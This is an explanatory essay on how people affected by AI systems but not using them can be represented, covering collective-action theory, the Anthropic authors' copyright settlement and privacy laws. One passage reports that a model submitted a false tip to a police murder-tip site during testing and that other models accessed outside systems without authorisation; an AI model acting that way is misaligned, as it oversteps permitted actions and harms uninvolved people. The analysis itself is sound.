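# How people who do not use AI systems can be represented in decisions about their development

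## Who non-users are and what it takes to represent them

A non-user of an AI system is someone the system affects who is not its customer or user in the matter at issue. Novelists are non-users of a chatbot when a company trains it on their books, and a person on a video call is a non-user of the software another participant uses to record it. The label depends on the matter, so a novelist who pays for that same chatbot every month can still be a non-user where her books are concerned, because her subscription gave her no say over what the company copied.

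Companies that develop AI systems get constant feedback from their users through usage figures, cancelled subscriptions and complaints. Non-users mostly have to go through somebody else: a court, a data protection authority, a licensing body, a union, an ombudsperson (an independent official who investigates complaints), a local vote, or a panel of citizens that a company convenes. Some of these routes have leverage, meaning they can make a developer change, delay or abandon a decision about what to build, train on or release. Others lead only to a hearing or to payment afterwards.

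Researchers have other names for roughly the same people. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) is about people who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. This group only partly overlaps with non-users. The paper's twelve interviewees were three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers, and developers would not normally count as non-users. Requiring influence also excludes people who are harmed by an AI system but contributed nothing to any. An older term from the design literature, "indirect stakeholders", fits better because it covers everyone whom a system can affect without their interacting with it.

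### Five groups

Data subjects are the living people whom personal data is about. In May 2025, Meta began training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the European Union. These posts often name or picture people who have no Meta account.

Rightsholders own the copyright, or a related right, in a work. Some of the best known are the authors and publishers who sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for downloading their books from allegedly pirated collections. The US District Court for the Northern District of California made their settlement final in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

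Other people never published anything but were on a call while someone else's software was running. Justin Brewer, who says he has no account with the transcription company Otter.ai, sued it in August 2025, alleging that its note-taking tool recorded a meeting he had joined.

Impersonation targets are people whose face, voice or name an AI system reproduces without their consent. Around the start of 2026, for example, users of the social network X gave its chatbot, Grok, photographs of women to get sexualised versions back.

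These four groups overlap. A person in a faked photograph is usually a data subject too, and the photographer may hold the copyright in the original. The distinction matters because the law gives each group different grounds for a claim. An author can sue over a copied book even if the copying revealed nothing private about her, while someone whose voice was captured by a stranger's software has no copied work to sue over.

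Of all non-users, bystanders have the weakest basis for claiming a say. They are people affected by a system's actions, even if none of their data, work or likeness went into it. An incident in 2026 shows how easily someone can become one. On 18 July, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police take tips from the public about homicides. Claude submitted a false tip through the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then searched the site's tip records and found that the submission had been marked as spam and never forwarded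 to them.

The damage was therefore close to nil. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to Philadelphia, describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, all with "minimal real-world impact". That assessment seems fair but incomplete. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives would have had another lead to investigate, and a family might have heard that there was news. The police department made the same point in its statement, which mentioned "real victims, grieving families".

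None of these people had any dealings with Anthropic, and no customer was involved. The company was testing its own product, so development itself affected outsiders. Rules that begin to apply when a model goes on sale to the public would not have covered this kind of test. Similar cases occurred that summer. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), other Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests before release, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

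Afterwards, Anthropic investigated itself, briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Its report named none of the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to. Fortune reported that Anthropic also said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. Bystanders had no formal way to ask for that change or to check afterwards that it had worked.

### Why ordinary channels miss them

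The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can let it know by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave.

A ChatGPT subscriber can complain to the company, and can cancel if it ignores the complaint. Someone recorded by a stranger's meeting software has no subscription to cancel, so the company has little to fear from ignoring their complaint. They can still stop publishing online, decline calls, or take down their photographs. But doing so is a burden for them, and the developer will hardly notice because its revenue does not change. It also comes too late for anything already in a training set, since deleting a blog does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

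Withdrawal has some force when many people do it at once and hold something that others need. Ajmani and colleagues mention the moderators who made more than 8,000 Reddit forums private to protest the platform's data dealings with AI companies, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike over the threat to their jobs. These protesters already had roles in organisations that depended on their work, whereas a person in the background of someone else's holiday photograph has no such role.

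Prices do not reflect non-users' interests either. A company deciding whether to ship a feature compares what users will pay with what the feature costs to provide. Neither figure includes costs to third parties, which economists call externalities. Suppose, for illustration, that a meeting recorder is worth $12 a month to a host, who pays $10 for it, and that it costs the company $6 to provide. Together, the host and the company gain $6. If the host meets twenty people that month, and each would have paid $1 not to have the conversation recorded and stored on a stranger's server, those people lose $20. The overall result is a loss of $14, but the product still looks successful in the company's figures.

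In principle the twenty could club together and offer the company something to stop, or buy the host off. In practice they will not, for reasons that Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a large group wants something that all its members will enjoy whether or not they helped to get it, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. A little algebra makes the gap plain. Let *n* people each lose an amount *L*, and let a lawsuit or campaign cost *C* and succeed with probability *p*. The effort is worth making for the group as a whole if

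*p* × *n* × *L* > *C*,

but it is worth making for one person alone only if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If a million people each lose $20 and have an even chance of winning a dispute that costs $2 million, the group can expect to gain $10 million for its $2 million, but each person can expect to gain only $10. Asking everybody for $2 does not solve the problem, because one person's $2 has no visible effect on the outcome and everyone is equally tempted to keep it. The developer is a single organisation that bears its entire stake in the dispute and can hire lawyers accordingly.

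Olson allowed for exceptions. Small groups can organise, particularly if one member has enough at stake to pay the whole bill, and large groups can if membership is compulsory or brings some private benefit. A big publisher has enough at stake to pay for a case itself, but most individual writers do not. Even in the authors' case against Anthropic, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. For a writer with one book, that would cover little of the cost of a federal lawsuit. Many of the mechanisms for representing non-users are best understood as ways around Olson's inequality, by pooling claims, fixing a minimum sum per violation, or having somebody else pay the lawyer.

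His account also assumes that the members of the group know they are in it, which many non-users do not. The interview study did not include such people. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researcher chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, and accepted only people who had taken part in AI as researchers, developers, advocates or data contributors within the past two years, so everyone they interviewed knew of some connection with AI. Their findings on frustration and thwarted effort describe the informed end of the population. The Philadelphia police were at the other end, because for 81 days they did not know there was anything to be frustrated about.

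### Who ought to have a say

The usual argument for giving unheard people a voice is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some say in it. "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, is the best-known modern treatment of the principle. It starts from the problem that a democratic group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to decide who can vote. In practice, borders and ancestry settle membership by historical accident, whereas being affected by a decision at least seems a relevant reason for being included in it.

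Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the idea to AI and argue for a "Right to AI", an entitlement of individuals and communities to shape the systems that affect their lives. They give four reasons. AI systems influence who gets a loan or a university place, so democratic legitimacy calls for public input. Large datasets may fail to capture the values of minorities. Systems that filter information affect people's capacity to form their own views. Finally, the data came from society, so they regard it as a resource to be managed collectively.

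The argument from data, which is quoted most often in disputes over training, gives a claim only to people whose posts or books went into a model. It doesn't support the claim of a murder victim's family in Philadelphia, which is the same whether or not anything they wrote was in a training set. Of the proposed grounds for representation, being affected is the only one that clearly covers all five groups.

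The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it includes non-users, but it also includes everyone else. Goodin saw this problem himself and took it further than his critics had. Who is affected depends on which option the voters choose, and that choice depends on who votes, so the outcome cannot be used to decide who gets a vote. The principle therefore has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since almost anything might be put on the agenda, virtually everyone would get a vote on virtually everything. That seems absurd for a bridge or a local school, but the idea that everyone is affected is close to literally true of a general-purpose model that a company trains on much of the public web and offers in most countries. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is now a stakeholder in such systems.

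There are several ways to limit the principle. One replaces "affected" with "subjected", so that only people over whom a body claims authority are entitled to a say in what it does. This gives states a sensible electorate, but it would exclude all five groups here because AI companies do not claim authority over anyone. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it, which includes everybody but gives the mildly affected very little power. The idea is attractive, but someone has to measure the stakes. A third approach leaves the decision with a bounded group and gives outsiders a claim to compensation if it harms them.

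The objection is strong against giving every affected person a vote, but much weaker against giving every affected interest a representative. A regulator or a court can take account of a million people without holding a vote. Existing mechanisms are cruder than any of the theories. They pick out a definite event, such as the copying of a work or the capture of a voice, and admit only the people it happened to. This keeps the number of people manageable, but anyone affected by a model in a way that matches no recognised event gets nothing, however large their stake.

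### When users and non-users want different things

Representing non-users separately matters more because users cannot always speak for them. Sometimes the two groups' interests align, as when both want a chatbot that does not make up accusations. But when a user asks an image generator to undress a stranger, the product harms the stranger by doing what the user wants. A host who pays for automatic meeting notes would find them less useful if every guest could veto them.

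A lawsuit from September 2026 shows the conflict across the whole industry. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing advances for safety, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in the federal court for Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. They contend that customers get less for their subscriptions when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition.

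The claim rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American statute against agreements in restraint of trade, and the plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that they relied almost entirely on the executives' public statements, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations between companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered that the company saw no need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat that exchange as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. Levine (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that, as of 3 October, no defendant had responded to the complaint (*Buist v. Anthropic*, No. 3:26-cv-10693) and the court had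 certified no class.

Whatever the outcome of the case, subscribers could bring it because they had paid for a service and could claim they got too little for their money. American antitrust law lets people recover for that kind of loss to "business or property". If each company had instead decided on its own to speed up, a non-user worried about more false tips, or worse, would have had no such claim. That person bought nothing, and a company that speeds up on its own has made no agreement with anyone. On the question of how fast to develop AI, antitrust law therefore gives customers who want faster development a way into court, but offers no equivalent to bystanders who want it slower.

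Stan notes that the subscribers do not allege the companies' safety concerns are fake. They say they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. On that view, the suit would move the decision from four executives to public institutions in which non-users at least have a vote. It might, but an injunction by itself would only forbid the agreement, leaving the companies to compete on speed until a public body acted. Non-users also do not all agree on how fast AI should develop. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover, for example, may never have opened a chatbot and may want progress as quickly as possible.

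### The decisions at stake

Having a say is always having a say in some particular decision, and developers make at least five kinds that matter to non-users.

Data sourcing is the earliest decision, and it covers what to copy, whether to ask permission or pay for it, and what to filter out. Data subjects and rightsholders care about it more than any other decision. It is also one of the hardest to reverse, because removing a book's influence from a finished model generally means training again without the book.

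Developers also set training aims by deciding which behaviour to reward and which to discourage. Anthropic made such a decision in its adjustment after the unwanted form submissions. Companies also decide how to test a model, including whether to test it on the live internet.

Product defaults that sound trivial often matter to non-users. They determine whether a note-taker announces itself to everyone on the call, whether the recordings go into training unless someone objects, and whether an image tool accepts a photograph of a real person. A company can change such a setting in an afternoon, so outside pressure has the least to overcome here.

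Release covers whether a model is made available, when, to whom, and in what form. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and the copies can't all be recalled later. Withdrawal is the decision to switch off a feature, delete a dataset or retire a model. Non-users ask for withdrawal most often because they tend to learn of the other decisions only once a product exists.

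### Six tests of leverage

The standard measure of public participation is a ladder that Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, published in 1969. The lowest of its eight rungs are manipulation and therapy, where officials aim to educate or "cure" the participants. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these tokenism because participants may speak but have no assurance that officials will act on what they say. At the top are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Mushkani and colleagues report that ordinary AI practice leaves users at informing or consultation at best. They outline their own ladder for AI. On its two lowest tiers, people fill in optional surveys or a company includes limited user feedback in its plans. Both tiers are for users, so non-users do not reach even the lowest one.

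Arnstein was right to ask how much power people really have, but six separate questions work better than a single scale, which hides too much. A lawsuit, for example, can end in an order that a company must obey, which seems to place it high on the scale. But the order can come years after the copying, and most of the people concerned may never have met the lawyers who brought the case.

1. Who may invoke the mechanism? In court this is the matter of standing, the legal right to bring a claim or objection. Elsewhere the power to start may lie with an approved association, a public official or the developer. If only the developer can convene a panel, the panel exists for as long as the developer finds it useful.

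2. What information can it compel? Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit can demand internal documents; a citizens' panel usually sees what its hosts choose to show it. Ajmani and colleagues put information at the bottom of their own three-rung ladder, with consent above it and agency, the capacity to shape the outcome, on top, and they hold that nobody can reach a higher rung without the lower ones. For a person taking part directly that seems right. Representation can relax it, since a representative with access to the facts can act for people who have never heard of the system.

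3. Does it come before the decision or after? This matters most where reversal is hardest, so a late objection to a default setting may still do its work while a late objection to published weights cannot.

4. Does it bind, price or only advise? A binding mechanism takes an option away. A price leaves the option open and charges for it, and whether that changes anything depends on the sum: a developer that expects to earn $100 million from a dataset will pay $10 million for it and carry on, but will think again at $200 million. Advice works only through embarrassment or persuasion.

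5. Do the representatives answer to the people they represent? Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), separated several things that the word can mean. People may authorise a representative beforehand or hold one to account afterwards, as voters do. A representative may resemble them, which is what a panel drawn by lot provides. Or a representative may act for them, pursuing their interests while staying responsive to what they want. The meanings come apart easily among non-users. A lawyer for a million strangers acts for them without having been their choice, and a panel that mirrors the population perfectly owes the population no explanation of its verdict.

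6. Who is left out? Every mechanism has an entry condition, such as a registered copyright, residence in a certain state, or simply having found out in time. For the family in Philadelphia it is hard to name one whose condition they would have met.

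## Class actions, and what authors won from Anthropic

A class action is a lawsuit in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group. The other class members don't have to hire a lawyer or come to court, and many don't know they have a claim when the case begins. Of the mechanisms open to non-users in the United States, it deals most directly with Olson's problem, that a dispute can be worth millions to a group even though no member has enough at stake to pursue it alone.

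### Why anyone sues over $30

*Class Action Lawsuits* (Lewis and Freeman, 2018), a primer for the US Congress, gives the example of a company that costs a million consumers $30 each. Hardly any of them would sue alone. As the former federal judge Richard Posner put it, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30", but the consumers' combined claims are worth $30 million.

Pooling works because it changes whose sums matter. Class lawyers usually take a share of whatever they win, and get nothing if they lose. Call that share *f*, and let the other letters mean what they did in Olson's inequality: a chance *p* of winning, *n* people who each lost *L*, and a cost *C*. A lawyer can afford to bring the case if

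*f* × *p* × *n* × *L* > *C*.

A lawyer who takes a quarter of the recovery and has an even chance of winning can expect $3.75 million for representing all one million consumers, but only $3.75 for representing one of them.

Statutory damages raise *L* because the law sets a sum for each violation, which plaintiffs can collect without proving what they lost. Some privacy and biometric laws set such sums for people recorded or scanned without their consent. A novelist whose book a company downloaded once might struggle to prove a loss much above the cover price, but US copyright law allows $750 to $150,000 per work. The top of that range is reserved for wilful infringement, and the minimum can fall to $200 for innocent infringement. The authors' settlement with Anthropic covers 482,460 works, which comes to $362 million at $750 each and $72.4 billion at $150,000 each. Even a 2% chance of paying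 the maximum has an expected cost of about $1.45 billion, so a defendant can have reason to settle even if it thinks it will probably win.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), courts and commentators worry that defendants in class actions will settle weak claims rather than risk ruin. They also worry that the class's lawyers, who have far more at stake than any one member, may accept a settlement that pays them well and their clients badly.

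### From complaint to payment

The plaintiffs start by filing a complaint, which sets out what the defendant did, which law it broke and who belongs to the proposed class. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiffs would have no case even if every fact in the complaint were true. If the judge disagrees, the two sides move on to discovery, in which each can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

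The plaintiffs then ask the judge to certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. They have to show that:

- the group is too large for everyone to join the suit individually (more than 40 people is generally enough);
- its members share at least one question whose answer is central to all their claims;
- the named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the rest;
- the named plaintiffs and their lawyers will protect everyone's interests.

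If the judge refuses to certify the class, the named plaintiffs are left with only their own claims, and when those are for $30, the case usually ends. If the judge agrees, the company faces the claims of the whole group, and most cases settle.

A class settlement binds people who took no part in negotiating it, so a judge must approve it. The judge first checks whether the deal looks reasonable enough to put to the class. In a case about money, an administrator then notifies the members, who can claim their share, opt out and keep the right to sue for themselves, or stay in and object. After a hearing, the judge decides whether the terms are "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge can reject the settlement but can't rewrite it. Payment comes last, and an appeal can delay it.

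### A court order or a cheque

Rule 23 has separate routes for people who want a company to stop doing something and people who want money from it.

A class can seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, if the defendant has treated the whole group the same way. Civil rights suits over discrimination are the standard example. Members of an injunction class have no automatic right to opt out, since a company can hardly stop a general practice for some members and continue it for others.

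To sue for money, the plaintiffs must also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives. Members must get notice and a chance to opt out. The Supreme Court has also held that every member who receives damages must have suffered a "concrete injury", which generally means a harm close to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. Having one's book copied easily qualifies, but a vaguer grievance, such as that AI is developing too fast, almost certainly does not.

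For a non-user who wants to change what a developer builds, a class action for an injunction is better than one for money, such as the authors' case against Anthropic. But an injunction class is harder to finance, because an injunction produces no fund from which to pay the lawyers. They need a statute that makes the losing side pay, or a client or charity willing to cover their fees.

### People who never clicked "I agree"

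Users of a service often can't bring a class action. Many companies' terms of service send disputes to arbitration, a private procedure without a judge or jury, and require each customer to proceed alone. The Supreme Court upheld such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which left many customers with $30 claims that are rarely worth pursuing individually. Other terms allow lawsuits, but only in a court the company chooses.

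Non-users are better off here. Arbitration depends on agreement, and a person who never opened an account hasn't agreed to anything, so courts generally will not hold them to the terms. A court may, however, bind somebody who is trying to claim a benefit under the contract, or somebody whose agent signed it for them.

The difficult case is a novelist who subscribes to a chatbot trained on her books. Suppose the terms she accepted cover "any dispute" between her and the company. The company can argue that this includes a dispute about her books. She can answer that the copying had nothing to do with her subscription, since the company would have copied the books anyway. The result will depend on the clause's wording and on the judge. The parties may also fight over which court hears the case, as they did in a suit against xAI over images made with Grok.

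### Pirated books and bought ones

In August 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic. According to IP Update, the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It had also bought print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It wanted a central digital library containing, in its own words, "all the books in the world".

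Anthropic's defence was fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh several factors, including what the copier used the work for and how the copying affected the market for it. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025, before certifying a class. Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025) reproduces the judge's summary of the ruling. Alsup found that training Claude on the authors' books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also a fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy and the company did not pass it on to anyone. But Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library". The law firm Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) explains that the dispute over the pirated copies would go to trial.

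ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes Alsup calling the piracy of books that were on sale "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company trains on the copies at once and then discards them. But he did not need to decide the case on that basis, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again. The ruling therefore did not fully settle whether a developer infringes copyright if it downloads pirated books, trains on them and then deletes them.

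Rightsholders disliked the part of the ruling about training. The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for them, argued in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that Alsup had glossed over the effect on the market, which it regards as the most important factor in fair use. Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, had similar doubts. Two days after Alsup's ruling, he ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* on the evidence before him, but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

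Alsup's ruling, though, left for trial only the question of where Anthropic got its copies. An author who objected to any training on her novel had no argument left in his court. Under his reasoning, a developer needed only to buy a copy lawfully, even second-hand.

### What Anthropic paid for

Alsup certified a class for the piracy claims in July 2025. Anthropic asked the appeals court to review that decision, and the request was still pending when the two sides agreed to settle in August. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion and would not get any of it back if few people filed claims. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who later took over the case, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

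In her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Martínez-Olguín noted that $3,000 per work is four times the ordinary minimum of $750 in statutory damages. Several objectors said the amount, about 2% of the maximum, was too low. She replied that the class could have won nothing at trial, and that even a verdict of many billions would have been risky because courts have doubted whether such large totals of statutory damages are constitutional.

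Discovery contributed substantially to the size of the fund. The judge noted that the class lawyers had enlarged the class by uncovering the full extent of the alleged copying. The main rulings were public, but outsiders learned less than the lawyers did, and learned it later, because some filings stayed sealed until 21 January 2026, less than three weeks before the opt-out deadline.

The administrator gathered addresses from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers and commercial sources such as Amazon, and delivered a notice to someone connected with 99.5% of the listed works. By 16 April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%, up from 54% in March. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the usual rate in class actions at around 10%, and attributes part of the late surge to the Guild's own campaign. Writers had professional bodies that could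 urge them to claim, and a list of titles to check. Most non-users have neither, so a similar response rate from them is unlikely.

Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel heard about the settlement from a friend on 10 February 2026, one day after the deadline, and then had a stroke. She told the court that she could not understand the notice, which had come without a Spanish translation. Martínez-Olguín allowed Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, to opt out late. Martínez-Olguín refused the same request from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills to whom the administrator had sent three notices, so he is bound by a settlement he tried to leave. Class actions are supposed to bind members in this way. Anthropic was paying to end the dispute, and would have paid less if members could leave at any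 time.

In return, Anthropic got a fairly narrow release, covering its acquisition and copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025. Class members can still sue over anything a model outputs and anything Anthropic does later. One objector complained that the release was too narrow, which puzzled the judge, since a narrow release is good for the class. The narrow release also stops the settlement from working as a licence. A federal court rejected the proposed Google Books settlement in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims.

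Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. The judge counted this as a benefit to the class. Destroying the files probably won't affect Claude, because Anthropic also stated in the agreement that none of its commercially released language models had any part of either collection in their training data.

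### Who got the money

The class lawyers first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million, and got $101.6 million. Martínez-Olguín started with the hours they had worked or expected to work, which came to $27.1 million at their normal rates. She multiplied that by 3.75 to reward them for the result and the risk. Their second request would have required a multiplier of 6.92, which she thought would be a windfall.

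The multiplier also affects which cases lawyers will take. If they collect 3.75 times the value of their time when they win and nothing when they lose, they break even on cases with about a 27% chance of success. At 6.92 times, they would have broken even at about 14%. Cutting the fee gave these authors more money, but a lower multiplier gives lawyers less reason to take a risky case, such as one a non-user brings on a new and doubtful legal theory.

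Bartz, Graeber and Johnson each received $15,000 for representing the class, instead of the $50,000 requested. They had given evidence under oath, travelled to several hearings and helped to negotiate the settlement and the plan for dividing the money. The Authors Alliance, a writers' non-profit, calculates in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* that $15,000 equals about five hours of their lawyers' time. Nobody elected the three representatives, and the class never voted on the settlement. The judge was the main check on the representatives, and she used her power at least on fees.

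About $1.38 billion was left after fees and costs. *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on the publishing watchdog blog Writer Beware, reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that this came to $3,127 for each claimed work. Two groups of lawyers then appealed over fees, and a class member appealed over the exclusion of unregistered books, among other things.

Payments still went ahead. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that money reached authors, including Milan, in the week of 23 November 2026, which the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website had given for the first round. The first instalment was $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. The rest depends on Anthropic's final deposit of $450 million plus interest. The company's stock market listing on 19 November made that deposit due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's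 $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

Many authors receive only half of the payment for their book, because the default is an equal split with the publisher while the book is under contract. The author's share of the first instalment is then about $1,102. Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were on the list, and Writer Beware estimates the publisher's share at $21 million. Authors who have taken back their rights are entitled to the full payment, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) describes publishers claiming half or all of the money for those books too. Wizards of the Coast owned about 400 Dungeons & Dragons works outright and could have kept the money, but Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) reports that the company is giving it to the writers.

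These disputes come from how the lawsuit defined the people it represented. It was for copyright owners, and a company that bought a novelist's rights is as much a rightsholder as the novelist. Their interests overlap when they are suing a pirate, but may differ on whether a model should learn to write like the novelist.

### The books that were not on the list

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files, and the settlement covers 482,460 works. Some of the difference is duplicates, but much of it comes from the settlement's conditions for including a book. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or ASIN, the standard numbers that publishers and Amazon use to identify books, and if its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The owner also had to have registered it either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

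The lawyers had a good legal reason to leave out people with awkward claims, because pooling works best when the claims are nearly identical. American law gives statutory damages only to owners who registered in time, and early registration also counts as evidence that the copyright is valid. Limiting the class to works that met these conditions let the lawyers prove hundreds of thousands of claims from the same kinds of records. Otherwise, the court would have had to examine ownership and losses book by book, and it might never have certified the class.

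The difficult claims often came from people who had done nothing wrong. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, unsuccessfully asked the court to widen the class. Other authors found that their American publishers had never registered their books. Macmillan accepted that this was "largely our mistake" and promised to pay those authors what they would have received, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. That promise is hard to carry out because Macmillan has to establish that Anthropic downloaded each book, and Writer Beware believes that only one of the two pirate collections is publicly available.

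None of these people could object to the settlement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that outsiders lack standing, since the deal does not affect their rights. The Authors Alliance thought that the most substantial objections had come from outside the class, and pointed out that the people who made them are still free to sue. Some authors already have, as has the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul*. But the owner of an unregistered book would gain little by suing, because without statutory damages she has to prove what she actually lost, which may be not much more than $30.

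### What the objectors asked for

Some class members wanted more than money. One objector asked the court to have Anthropic's models deleted, and another wanted the company to stop training on scanned books. Others proposed new licensing schemes or a requirement that Claude cite its sources. These demands concerned what a developer trains on and how its product behaves, so they were the closest the case came to giving non-users a say in development.

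Martínez-Olguín overruled all of them as "beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder". She had little choice, because she could only approve or reject the deal, not add terms to it, and after Alsup's ruling the class had no live claim that training itself was unlawful. If she had rejected the settlement, a trial could have established at most that Anthropic should not have kept a pirated library.

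An appeal might have achieved more, because the appeals court could have reconsidered whether training is fair use. Its answer would have bound every federal trial court in the western states, where most of the large AI companies are based. One objector asked for a trial. By settling, the class gave up a chance to change the law on training in return for a guaranteed payment, and Alsup's ruling remained one trial judge's opinion, which other courts are free to ignore. Most authors would probably have made the same choice for $3,000, but it also affected writers who were outside the class and had no say in it.

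### Does paying change how developers get data?

The sceptical view is that Anthropic bought its way out of the lawsuit. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reported that some authors consider $3,100 a title small compensation for a large and continuing threat. Anthropic could certainly afford the $1.5 billion settlement, since its share offering when it listed was worth $81.3 billion, more than fifty times as much. No model went offline, and payment arrived long after the downloads, most of which date from 2021 and 2022.

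The Authors Guild says in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) that downloading books from pirate sites on an industrial scale now "carries a hefty price tag". On this view, the payment matters because it may deter other developers from pirating books.

A rough calculation supports the Guild. Suppose buying and scanning a used book costs $20. Seven million of them would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic paid. The settlement was about $214 per file when averaged over all seven million downloads, including those for which Anthropic paid nothing. On those figures, a developer should buy books rather than pirate them if it thinks its chance of having to pay such a settlement is more than about one in eleven, and after a case this prominent it would be rash to assume a lower chance.

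But the price gives developers a reason only to buy books, not to ask authors for permission. An author earns just the usual royalty when a company buys a new copy of her novel, and nothing when it buys a second-hand one. Under Alsup's ruling, the company may then train on either. A developer would have a reason to ask permission only if another court took a stricter view of training, or if it wanted something that shops don't sell, such as clean digital files. Collective licences are meant to create a market for that permission.

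There is little evidence so far that the settlement has changed anyone's behaviour. Anthropic was buying and scanning print books before Alsup ruled, so the settlement can't have caused this, though it is sometimes offered as an example. The company had also already decided to stop training on some of the pirated copies. Fear of being sued under copyright law may have influenced both decisions, but that fear would have existed without this class action. Other developers' behaviour since August 2025 would be better evidence, but their purchasing records are normally secret until somebody sues. A new case may make some of those records public. Faisal reports that in the same week that the first payments arrived, another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries.

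## Class actions by people recorded or scanned without consent

People whose voices were recorded by a stranger's software on a video call are harder to organise than the authors who sued Anthropic, and they usually can't prove a financial loss. But a few American laws allow statutory damages for illegal recordings or face scans, even if the victim never dealt with the company responsible.

### Three laws that need no contract

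The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 forbids intentionally intercepting other people's calls, conversations or electronic messages. Its big gap is that one party's consent is enough under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), so a host who turns on a note-taking tool can consent for everybody on the call. That consent doesn't count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). *Section 2520* of the U.S. Code lets a court award either the victim's losses plus the violator's profits or statutory damages, whichever is higher. Statutory damages are $100 a day or $10,000, whichever is greater.

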